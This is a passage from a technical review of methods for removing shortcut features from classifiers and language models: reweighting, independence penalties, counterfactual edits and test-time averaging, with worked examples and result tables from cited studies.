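If the causal graph is wrong, the penalty may fall as intended while the model gets worse. A steep loss of accuracy is one sign of this, since the marginal penalty penalizes even a perfect classifier when Y and Z are associated. Kavak and colleagues' results for adversarial training may be an example. In this method, a second network is trained to predict Z from the first network's representation, and the first is trained to prevent this. Their version ignores the label, so it favours the marginal signature, although MNLI is an anticausal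 task. Worst-group accuracy fell to 35.6%.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the penalty is wrong, because the right penalty also lowers accuracy somewhat when the model stops using a helpful cue. Testing the model on edited texts is a more direct check, as with the swapped adjectives in the clothing task.

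## Shortcut removal with reweighting and auxiliary labels

An independence penalty leaves the association between label and shortcut in the training data and discourages the model from using it. Makar and colleagues first remove the association by giving some training examples more weight than others, then add a penalty. Training requires an auxiliary label V that gives the value of the shortcut Z for each example, but the trained model predicts from the input alone.

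One of their tasks is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Y is the kind of bird, V is the background (water or land), and both affect the image X. Y and V are associated, for instance because of where people took the photographs, but neither affects the other. The method also assumes that:

- the label affects the image only through one part, the bird itself, which the background does not alter and which the image fully reveals;
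- every combination of bird and background occurs in the training data (overlap).

### The unconfounded distribution

Among the distributions that keep the shares of waterbirds and landbirds fixed but let their association with the background vary, Makar and colleagues single out the unconfounded distribution, P°, in which Y and V are independent. They prove that the best predictor under P° is also the best risk-invariant predictor for this family. The argument has three steps:

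1. Under P°, the background gives no information about the kind of bird, so the best predictor uses only the bird.
2. The appearance of each kind of bird is the same throughout the family, so a predictor that uses only the bird has the same expected loss everywhere.
3. No predictor does better under P°. A rival risk-invariant predictor also has the same loss everywhere, so it cannot do better on any other member of the family.

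For example, a blurred bird over water might look equally like a gull and a warbler. If half the training birds are waterbirds and 90% of each kind appear on the matching background, the best predictor for the training data gives a 90% probability that the bird is a waterbird, while the best predictor under P° gives 50%.

### Weights and their cost

To imitate P° with the training data, each example gets the weight

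u(y, v) = P(y) P(v) / P(y, v)

With 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, the weights are:

| Bird | Background | Examples | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | water | 450 | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
| Waterbird | land | 50 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Landbird | land | 450 | 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
| Landbird | water | 50 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 250 |

The weighted loss equals the loss under P° on average, but it has high variance. The 100 mismatched photographs carry half the total weight, and each counts nine times as much as a matched one. If losses vary equally within all four groups, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average over 360 photographs. With 99% agreement, the ten mismatched photographs would each have a weight of 50, and the weighted average would be about as noisy as a plain average over 40 photographs.

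Relying on so few examples causes other problems. *SAGE* (2026) warns that repeating the same rare examples encourages overfitting, and instead generates synthetic images for underrepresented groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that a very small group may not represent the population it comes from. For instance, fifty waterbirds on land might all come from the same park.

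### The weighted penalty

Makar and colleagues add a penalty to reduce this variance. They split the model into a part φ, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a part h, which turns the representation into a prediction. Training minimises

Σ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(φ(X) with V = 0, φ(X) with V = 1)

where ℓ is the loss, α sets the strength of the penalty, and MMD, which measures how far apart two distributions are, uses the same weights.

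This is a marginal penalty, which is normally wrong for an anticausal task. It is correct here because the weights make Y and V independent, so an invariant predictor's output is independent of V both overall and given the label. The penalty compares two groups instead of the four in a conditional penalty, so it is less noisy in small batches. Makar and colleagues prove, for linear models, that a strict marginal penalty without the weights rules out the best risk-invariant predictor.

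They choose α and the kernel's bandwidth by a two-step cross-validation:

1. Compute the weighted MMD on each of five held-out parts of the data, and discard any settings for which a t-test finds that the average differs from zero (p < 0.05).
2. Among the remaining settings, choose those with the best weighted performance.

The first step guards against a penalty that is low only on the training data. Neither step needs data in which the association has changed. But a t-test on five values can easily miss a real dependence, so a representation that passes may still depend on V.

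### Two theoretical results

Makar and colleagues prove that if the MMD under P° is at most τ, then for every target distribution in the family

expected loss on the target < expected loss under P° + 2τ

A small MMD limits how much the loss for each kind of bird can differ between backgrounds. Changing how often each kind appears on each background can therefore add at most τ per label to the loss. The proof assumes that the representation determines the true label exactly, and that the functions used to compute the MMD include the loss and its product with the label. The first assumption does not quite hold in the bird experiments, where 1% of the labels are flipped at random.

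They also argue that the penalty reduces the training data needed, even when Y and V are unrelated. It rules out models whose predictions depend on the background, which leaves fewer ways to fit the training data by chance. It keeps the best risk-invariant predictor because that predictor's MMD under P° is zero.

For linear models, they compare upper bounds on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Lower complexity means that the training loss is a better guide to the loss on new data. If A is the largest allowed length of the weight vector and n the number of examples, the bounds are

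without the penalty: A √(B_R² + B_V²) / √n

with the penalty at zero: A B_R / √n

B_V is the largest size of the input along the direction in which the average image differs between backgrounds, and B_R is the largest size of the rest. If the two are equal, the penalty halves the number of examples needed to reach a given bound. If B_V is three times B_R, the penalty cuts that number to a tenth. These are upper bounds for linear models, so they do not show that the penalty would reduce the number of examples a deep network needs by as much.

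### Experiments on birds and X-rays

Makar and colleagues made the bird images by pasting gulls and warblers onto land and water backgrounds, and trained a ResNet-50 on 20 versions of the data. When 90% of the training backgrounds matched the bird, the full method did best, especially on test data where the association between bird and background had changed most. Most of the gain came from the weighted penalty used during training.

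When Y and V were unrelated in training, the models with the penalty again did best, as the data-saving argument predicts. But this experiment used 500 hand-picked backgrounds that were easy to tell apart. With the full set of backgrounds, which included water that mostly reflected trees, no method was clearly better than the others.

In the medical experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as V. Makar and colleagues selected training data in which 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. They then tested on data with the same association and on data with none. The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, averaged over five runs:

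| Training method | Same association | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Marginal penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional penalty without weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The full method scored highest when the association was absent, but its score still fell by 0.10, so it was not risk-invariant. The conditional penalty gave the steadiest scores, but they were lower. Standard training should have benefited from the shortcut on familiar data, yet it did much worse there than weighting. Its standard errors were above 0.06, which suggests that some of its runs went badly, so the comparison with standard training is unreliable.

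### The same weights under other causal graphs

Weights that make Y and V independent do not always produce a good predictor. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, applied this kind of balancing to tasks with four different causal structures. Three used images of handwritten digits with coloured noise as the shortcut, and one used reviews with meaningless suffixes. They tested on data with no association between shortcut and label:

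| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, anticausal | unbalanced | 72% | 38% |
| Digits, anticausal | balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Helpful votes, causal | only the labels balanced | 56% | 9% |
| Helpful votes, causal | balanced | 58% | 40% |
| Digits with a second, unrecorded shortcut | balanced | 65% | 56% |
| Digits, with the colour depending on both label and shortcut | balanced | 67% | 0% |

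Balancing worked well in the first task, which fits Makar and colleagues' assumptions. In the last task, the label and the shortcut jointly determine the colour, so the data contain a shared part that the assumptions exclude. Schrouff and colleagues recommend a conditional penalty there.

Makar and colleagues say that their results extend to causal tasks if the association is purely spurious. Schrouff and colleagues conclude that balancing in these tasks gives a risk-invariant predictor that is not the best one, and they recommend a marginal penalty without balancing instead. In a causal task, weights that depend on the label also change which texts are common for each value of the shortcut. The experiment is weak evidence that balancing makes the predictor worse. Accuracy on the training distribution fell from 66% to 57%, but the higher figure came from a model that could still use the suffix.

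### Several or unknown shortcuts

A hospital may record dozens of facts about each patient without knowing which ones a model could use as shortcuts. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) uses the example of detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The type of camera affects the photograph and may be associated with the eye disease. Kidney disease is also associated with the eye disease but does not directly change the photograph, so a model does not need to be corrected for it.

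They keep an auxiliary label only if it passes two tests:

1. It is still associated with Y after conditioning on all the other auxiliary labels.
2. It is still associated with X after conditioning on Y and all the other auxiliary labels.

The second test is unreliable on raw images, which have too many dimensions. Zheng and Makar therefore train a model on half the data to predict all the auxiliary labels from the image, then run the test on the model's outputs for the other half.

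Counting examples in each group doesn't work when V has many values or is continuous. Zheng and Makar use permutation weighting, which shuffles the labels Y to break their link with V. It then trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of Y and V from shuffled ones. A pair's weight is the probability that it is shuffled divided by the probability that it is real. In the bird example, a mismatched pair makes up 5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so its weight is again 5. For the penalty, they replace MMD with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can handle many labels of any type.

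In the bird experiment, two of the twelve auxiliary labels marked shortcuts, one for the background and one for black patches that imitated camera faults. The method found exactly these two in all ten runs. When the second test used raw images, the method found both in only one run.

The results on retinal photographs are less impressive. In training, black patches appeared with 90% of healthy eyes and 10% of diseased ones, and the test data reversed this. The AUROC was 0.72 with the full method, 0.69 with standard training and 0.68 with weights alone. Zheng and Makar say that their method "vastly outperforms" the others, but the gap is only about one standard error.

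### Penalties based on estimated causal effects

The methods so far treat each feature as either a shortcut or not. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, instead estimate how much each attribute affects the label and train the classifier to show the same effect. For each attribute, the penalty is the average of

(f(x) − f(x′) − TE)²

where x′ is a counterfactual edit of x with the attribute changed, and TE is the estimated effect of that change on the label. If TE is zero, the penalty encourages counterfactual invariance. If it is not, the penalty encourages the prediction to change by the right amount.

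An analyst can determine the attribute's effect on the label from the data if, for example, annotators label the text using only its content and the analyst can edit the attribute. This isn't possible when an unrecorded cause affects both the attribute and the label. In synthetic sentences with such a cause, the true effect was zero, but the estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.70 as the attribute's agreement with the cause rose from 50% to 99%.

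Kumar and colleagues prove that training can produce a classifier that ignores a spurious attribute despite such errors. Their proof covers a simplified linear model with one causal and one spurious attribute, and requires only that the spurious attribute's estimated effect be smaller than the causal attribute's. However, it uses a different penalty, which shrinks the weight on each attribute in inverse proportion to its estimated effect. With the squared penalty above, an estimate of 0.70 pushes the classifier towards using an attribute that it should ignore.

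The method still helped in practice. Kumar and colleagues tested it on tweets where the author's race was associated with the sentiment label. They expect the true effect of race to be zero, but the estimate reached 0.37 when the association was strongest. Even so, their classifier depended on race less than those trained with the other methods, and its accuracy was similar to that of standard training. They give no guarantee for anticausal tasks, which Makar and colleagues' method is designed for.

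### Work since 2025

Recent work reduces the need to record V by hand. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) studies classifiers that first score an image for readable concepts, such as "hooked seabird beak" or "harbor", and then predict the label from the scores. A user marks the concepts that should not matter, and the model's scores for them serve as V in permutation weighting. Because a few very large weights can make training unstable, Enouen and Galhotra also blend images of the unwanted concepts into low-weight examples, for instance adding bamboo to a waterbird on water.

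They tested this on two kinds of model with feedback from six users. These are the worst-group accuracies on bird photographs:

| Training | First model (PIP-Net) | Second model (Post-hoc CBM) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 26% |
| Ordinary retraining without the marked concepts | 73% | 33% |
| Weights only | 74% | 56% |
| Weights and altered images | 79% | 52% |

The second model's results with weights had standard deviations of about 15 percentage points, so its last two figures are not meaningfully different.

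Language models also benefit when the training data really are balanced. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models to judge whether a maths solution was correct. Each solution came with a statement of the user's opinion, which was strongly associated with the label in training and had the reverse association in testing. After standard fine-tuning, the average AUROC was 0.08, so the models mostly ranked wrong solutions above correct ones. After fine-tuning on balanced data, it was 0.79, or only 0.69 when the models also learned to predict the input text. They use balanced training as a benchmark for their own method, which aims for the same optimal predictor without retraining.

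### Errors in V and missing groups

Weighting is sensitive to errors in V because mislabeled examples from the large groups can make up much of a small group. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 bird photographs have the wrong background label. Of the 100 truly mismatched photographs, 90 are still labeled as mismatched, but so are 90 of the 900 matched ones. Half the photographs with high weights are therefore matched.

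Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) derive formulas for this effect in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. In the bird example, the formulas imply that the background matches the bird in 74% of the data after weighting, down from 90% but still above the intended 50%. The paper also proves, for a simplified linear model, that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as the error rate rises, until at 50% weighting is no better than standard training.

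Stromberg and colleagues suggest doing without V. They first train a heavily restricted model that tends to learn only the shortcut, then give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. On several public datasets, this did better than methods that rely on V once 5% of the recorded values of V were wrong. Another option, used in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), is to record V carefully for a small part of the data and use that part to learn the weights for the rest. That method lost little worst-group accuracy when up to 40% of the class labels (Y) in the remaining data were wrong, but the test did not cover errors in V.

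Weighting cannot help if a group is missing. If all 500 waterbirds are on water and all 500 landbirds are on land, every photograph has a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so weighted training is the same as standard training, and the code gives no warning. Adding the penalty makes the result worse, because a representation that is independent of the background is then also independent of the kind of bird, so the cross-validation should reject every accurate model. A developer should therefore count the examples in each group before training.

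*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this extreme case a perfect spurious correlation. Zheng and Makar say no learning method can generalise to the missing groups without strong assumptions or additional data. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) tries to supply this additional information with broader class labels, such as "bird" for both waterbirds and landbirds, which indicate what kind of object the classifier should attend to.

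## Counterfactual edits in training and at prediction time

Counterfactual edits can supply examples that the data lack, which reweighting cannot do. If every horror film in a training set has a bad review, an editor can rewrite one of those reviews as a good review of the same film, or as an equally bad review of a comedy. Developers can train a model on the edited texts, or leave the model unchanged and average its predictions over several edited versions of each new text.

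Contrast sets change the label and keep the shortcut, for example by turning a negative review of a horror film into a positive one. Editors can instead keep the label and change the shortcut, here the genre, by making the film a comedy. Either kind of edit can remove the association between shortcut and label. Suppose 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative and 80 of 100 comedy reviews are positive. If editors reverse the opinion in every review and add the edited reviews to the originals, they get 400 reviews, 100 for each combination of genre and opinion. Reversing the genre in every review instead gives the same counts.

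Genre edits work only if someone has identified genre as a shortcut, and they don't address other shortcuts. Opinion edits also address shortcuts nobody has noticed, because every word the editors leave unchanged now appears equally often with both labels. But this is also true of useful words, so a model may learn to rely only on the kinds of words that editors change.

### Making and checking edits

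The easiest way to make edits is to swap words from a list, but this ignores context. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Christians go to church". Changing "Christians" to "Jews" also requires changing "church" to "temple", which a single swap misses. In another example, changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight" removes an insult, so the edit changes the label as well as the shortcut.

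People can take context into account, but they are slow and expensive. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowdworkers reversed the opinion in film reviews and changed the relation between sentences in natural language inference. They spent about five minutes on each review, and the whole project cost $10,778. The researchers inspected every revised review and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Other workers checked the labels on the sentence pairs, and about 9% of that data was discarded.

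Editors also disagree about what to change. Some changed the star rating mentioned in a review, while others made praise sarcastic by putting it in quotation marks. When two editors revised the same review, only 25.5% of the positions changed by either were changed by both. The overlap was 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest.

Language models can easily write fluent edits, but they may alter things that should stay fixed. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, describe a doctor who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records their readings. A language model that imitates this doctor's notes may treat the readings as part of the style and invent some for another patient. Because many features of a text are correlated, *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*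 (2024) edits a model's internal representation of the text instead of the words.

Each kind of failure calls for a different check:

| Failure | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes too | an insult becomes harmless | ask people to label the edited text |
| Another feature changes | the note gains invented blood pressure readings | compare the edits with real notes by the same doctor about similar patients |
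| The text becomes unnatural | the wording shows that someone has revised it | train a classifier to tell edited texts from originals |

The last check can reveal problems even in human edits. BERT distinguished the revised film reviews from the originals with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It could barely do so for the sentence pairs.

Matton and colleagues used Claude Opus to edit the gender of people in short biographies. Claude Sonnet judged each edit, and if it failed, Claude Opus could try once to correct it. Automatic checks then confirmed, among other things, that the pronouns matched the intended gender and that the edited text was between 0.75 and 1.30 times the length of the original.

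### Training on swapped identity terms

Garg and colleagues studied classifiers that detect toxic comments. A standard classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. They compared three remedies:

- **Blindness** replaces every identity term with the same placeholder.
- **Augmentation** adds copies of comments with different identity terms and the original labels.
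- **Logit pairing** penalises the model for scoring a comment and its edited copy differently.

With logit pairing, training minimises

Σ [ J(f(x), y) + λ |g(x) − g(x′)| ]

where J is the usual loss, x′ is a randomly chosen edit of x, and g is the model's score before conversion to a probability. The same idea extends to paired prompts in reinforcement learning.

The table shows how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed on average when Garg and colleagues swapped identity terms in short, non-toxic comments:

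| Method | Terms used in training | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Augmentation had little effect, perhaps because it rewards the model for labelling both versions correctly but not for giving them the same score. On artificial non-toxic sentences, it even increased the average change, from 0.180 to 0.226. Logit pairing almost eliminated the dependence on terms used in training, but most of the dependence on other terms remained. Overall performance was nearly identical for all the methods.

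Equal scores are a mistake when the identity term affects the label. Garg and colleagues expected this to be more common in toxic comments, so they also tried logit pairing on non-toxic comments alone. The model still became almost insensitive to identity terms in toxic comments, where the average change in score fell from 0.241 to 0.029. They also examined 83 toxic comments that the model classified correctly after standard training but not after logit pairing. In 27 of them, one of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term could change whether the comment was toxic.

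### Training on human revisions

Kaushik and colleagues used edits that change the label. They trained several models on 1,707 film reviews, on revised versions of those reviews, or on both. The table gives accuracy for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that here used only word frequencies:

| Training data | SVM, original reviews | SVM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
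|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,414 reviews) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than chance on the revisions. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, and editors had left such words in place. Training on both versions removed these associations and lowered accuracy on the original reviews by less than two percentage points compared with training on the same number of originals.

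Models trained on revised reviews have an advantage on the revised test reviews because the same group of workers wrote both, so text from other sources is a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Training on both original and revised reviews beat training on the same total number of original reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons. With both versions, BERT's accuracy was 85.1% on Amazon and 89.4% on Yelp, compared with 80.0% and 85.3% with originals alone.

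A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), uses a linear model to suggest why this works. Let x₁ be the strength of the opinion in a review and x₂ its genre, treated as a number. Each is the sum of a common cause and independent noise, and the label y equals x₁. If the common cause and each noise term have variance 1, regressing y on both gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0.

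The regression also uses genre if x₁ is measured with noise. With measurement error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 on measured opinion and 0.2 on genre, because genre provides some of the information about opinion that the error hides. The paper argues that a network trained on limited data has a similarly imperfect measure of opinion. Editing the opinion breaks its link with the common cause, so genre gets a weight of 0 even when the measurement is noisy.

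If this account is right, damaging the words that editors changed should make a model rely more on shortcuts, and damaging the other words should do the opposite. The researchers tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered the SVM's accuracy by about 11 percentage points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp.

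BERT's results were less clear. Replacing the other words lowered its accuracy by 16.1 points on film reviews and 13.6 on Yelp, but replacing the edited words lowered its accuracy on Yelp much more, by 31.4 points.

They also tried four automatic methods for reversing the sentiment of a review, all published between 2017 and 2020. These are BERT's accuracies on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts:

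| Training data | Amazon | Tweets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human revisions | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |
| Originals and automatic revisions | 61.8–78.4% | 62.7–79.3% | 77.1–84.7% |
| The same number of originals | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |

On Amazon reviews, all four automatic editing methods did worse than using more original reviews. Poor edits can therefore do more harm than good, although these methods predate modern language models.

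### The negative result for natural language inference

The evidence for natural language inference was already weaker in the 2019 study, which compared BERT models trained on about 8,300 sentence pairs, either all original or mostly revised. The model trained mostly on revised pairs was more accurate on pairs with a revised premise (64.6% versus 44.6%) but less accurate on original pairs (73.5% versus 77.8%). Neither test used sentences from a new source.

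Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran this missing comparison. They trained RoBERTa on the same revised dataset, on 8,300 unedited pairs, or on the 1,700 original pairs that workers had revised, then tested it on MNLI. Adding revisions to the 1,700 originals helped, but adding a similar number of new, unedited pairs worked as well. If, as they assume, a revision takes as long to write as a new example, paying for revisions has no obvious advantage.

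On Naik and colleagues' negation test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, models trained with revisions did worse than models trained on either set of unedited pairs, even the small one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors strengthened the association between negation and contradiction, for instance by using negation words to create contradictions.

### Edits guided by causal structure

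A developer who knows the shortcut can edit it while keeping other facts about each case fixed. Feder and colleagues wanted to predict medical conditions from notes without relying on the writer's style. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain doctors, so style and condition are associated. Ideally, every doctor would write a note about every patient.

To estimate what doctor B would have written about a patient, they find a similar patient whose final note doctor B did write. The two patients must have had the same doctor earlier in their stay, and similar medication and test results. The estimate is then

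patient's earlier note + (similar patient's final note − similar patient's earlier note)

where each note is a list of numbers produced by a language model. This is a difference-in-differences estimate, a standard method in economics. It assumes that a change of doctor affects the notes of similar patients in the same way.

The training notes came from one hospital system and the test notes from others. Compared with standard training, the edits raised precision (the share of the model's detections that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of true conditions it found) by more than 8. Extra notes that a language model generated without this matching helped less than reweighting or an independence penalty.

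They found a similar pattern in restaurant reviews. They selected training data in which the overall rating was correlated with whether a review mentioned the food, then tested the models on data where this correlation changed. Accuracy was 64% with standard training and 68% with reweighting. It was 75% when a language model rewrote each review in the style of matched examples that differed in whether they mentioned food, and 62% when the rewriting was unguided.

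Feder and colleagues argue that good edits also use data more efficiently than reweighting does. In the earlier bird example, reweighting made 1,000 photographs about as informative as 360. With exact edits, all 1,000 would count fully, and each would appear on both backgrounds. But their error bound includes a term for the difference between the edits and the true counterfactuals, and collecting more data does not reduce that term. In simulations, reweighting did better only when the edits were very inaccurate.

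### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Edits helped most when the test data resembled the edited examples, or when the association that the edits removed had changed between training and test. Feder and colleagues changed a known association and edited the feature responsible. Huang and colleagues tested on new kinds of text, which differed from the training data in many other ways too.

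Edited data are also less varied, because a small edit leaves most of a sentence unchanged. The revised dataset that Huang and colleagues used had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of unedited pairs. A model that has to handle new subjects may benefit more from new sentences than from edited versions of old ones.

In *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute weak generalization after training on counterfactual edits to what they call myopia, in which models learn to use the features that editors changed and ignore others that also matter. Suppose an editor turns "I checked my watch twice. Dull." into a positive review by changing only "dull" to "gripping". Checking one's watch now appears with both labels, so the model learns to ignore a real sign of boredom. A follow-up,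 *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), added two training constraints to counter this, which improved performance on new data by 1.0% to 5.9%. *PairCFR* (2024) addresses the same problem with contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar internal representations to some texts and different ones to others.

If myopia and a lack of variety are the problem, larger edits may work better than minimal ones. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely, and training on these rewrites worked better than training on the human revisions on most new datasets. The number of edits also matters. *CREST* (2023) found that machine-written edits equal to 4% of a film review dataset improved accuracy on every new dataset, but accuracy began to fall when the share reached 85%.

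Choosing which words to treat as relevant is also difficult. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, point out that a word's estimated effect on the label shrinks when a sentence has several words with the same sentiment. For example, deleting "superb" from "a superb and moving film" leaves the sentence positive. Their method estimates each word's probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS). PN alone would also miss "superb" here, but PS can help because it concerns what happens when the word is added to a sentence with the opposite sentiment. The method treats words with high values as relevant and the rest as spurious, then uses contrastive learning to train the classifier accordingly.

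### Averaging predictions over edits

People who use a language model often cannot retrain it. Matton and colleagues therefore edit the input at prediction time, using a method they call counterfactual test-time augmentation (CTTA):

1. Rewrite the text once for each value of the shortcut Z, leaving everything else unchanged.
2. Run the model on every version.
3. Take a weighted average of the predictions.

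With exact edits and fixed weights, the average is counterfactually invariant by construction, because every version of the text leads to the same set of edits.

To see what averaging does to the probabilities, let A be the part of the text that Z does not affect, and let p = P(Y = 1 | A) be the probability that the best invariant predictor would give. Matton and colleagues assume an anticausal task in which A and Z are independent given the label. They also assume that the model has learned the true probabilities in its training data, so that f(X(z)) = P(Y = 1 | A, Z = z). By Bayes' rule,

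P(Y = 1 | A, z) / P(Y = 0 | A, z) = [p / (1 − p)] × [P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0)]

The shortcut therefore multiplies the odds by a factor that is the same for every text. Taking logarithms turns this into a constant shift:

logit f(X(z)) = logit p + λ(z), where λ(z) = log [P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0)]

and logit p means log [p / (1 − p)].

Suppose Z = 1 in 95% of the training examples with label 1 and in 5% of those with label 0. Setting Z to 1 multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and setting it to 0 divides them by 19. A text with p = 0.8 has odds of 4, so the model's odds are 76 (a probability of 0.987) with Z = 1 and 4/19 (a probability of 0.174) with Z = 0. The equal-weight average of the two probabilities is 0.58.

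The best weights are the probabilities of each shortcut value given the rest of the text. For Z = 1, this is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77, which leaves 0.23 for Z = 0. The weighted average is 0.77 × 0.987 + 0.23 × 0.174 = 0.80, which restores the correct probability. The same calculation for other texts gives:

| Correct probability p | Prediction with Z = 1 | Prediction with Z = 0 | Equal-weight average | Best weight for Z = 1 |
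|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.826 | 0.013 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

Averaging with equal weights ranks the texts correctly, because when p rises, the prediction for every version rises, and so does any average with fixed weights. The AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it is the same as for the best invariant predictor. But the probabilities are poorly calibrated. For example, 80% of the texts that receive a probability of 0.58 have label 1.

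### Estimating the weights

The best weights depend on the training data, which the user usually doesn't have. Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability that the language model assigns to each edited text. If most attorneys in the training data were men, the model should assign a higher probability to a description of an attorney's work with "he" than to the same description with "she". Each version's weight is its probability divided by the total for all versions.

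This gives the best weights under two assumptions. The model's probabilities for whole texts must match the training data, and the edits must not differ in other ways that affect their probability, such as length or fluency. Matton and colleagues use three tests on a batch of unlabelled texts to look for violations or for cases where the weights hardly matter. If any test fails, they use equal weights:

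- **Shortcut strength.** The test measures how far changing the shortcut moves the model's log-odds, on average. In the example above, the shift is 2 × log 19 ≈ 5.9. The test fails below 0.5, because no choice of weights could then make much difference.
- **Weight collapse.** The test fails if the median weight for one shortcut value is above 0.8. This can happen if the editor's rewrites are consistently more fluent for one value than for another.
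- **Alignment.** As p rises in the table above, so does the best weight for Z = 1. The test checks for this pattern by ranking the texts by their average log-odds and by their estimated weights. It fails if the correlation between the two rankings is below 0.5.

Passing all three tests does not prove that the weights are right. Errors that preserve the general pattern can go unnoticed.

### Results on two tasks

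Matton and colleagues tested the method on the maths task described earlier, where the shortcut is the user's stated opinion of a solution ("correct", "incorrect" or "unsure"). They also tested it on a task where a model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is the person's gender. The six models had 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In both tasks, the training data had a 95/5 association between shortcut and label, and the test data reversed it.

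They fine-tuned each model either on the answer alone or on both the answer and the input text. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual share of positive labels, so lower is better.

| Method | Maths, text and answer | Maths, answer only | Occupation, text and answer | Occupation, answer only |
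|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.06 (0.89) | 0.08 (0.89) | 0.27 (0.57) | 0.38 (0.51) |
| Shortcut removed from the text | 0.66 (0.31) | 0.66 (0.37) | 0.92 (0.08) | 0.94 (0.12) |
| Equal weights | 0.70 (0.15) | 0.68 (0.16) | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.95 (0.15) |
| Estimated weights | 0.75 (0.14) | 0.65 (0.32) | 0.93 (0.05) | 0.81 (0.23) |
| Weights chosen by the tests | 0.73 (0.15) | 0.68 (0.16) | 0.93 (0.05) | 0.95 (0.15) |
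| Training on balanced data | 0.69 (0.13) | 0.79 (0.07) | 0.94 (0.07) | 0.95 (0.08) |

All the averaging methods did far better than using no edits. Of these methods, averaging with estimated weights did best when the models had also been trained to predict the text, as the theory suggests, and worst when they had been trained to predict only the answer. The three tests mostly identified the better option without information about how a model was trained.

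On the maths task, estimated weights even beat balanced training when the models had learned the text. Matton and colleagues suggest that the weights provide a second source of evidence about the label, because the model assigns a higher probability to a text when the stated opinion fits the solution.

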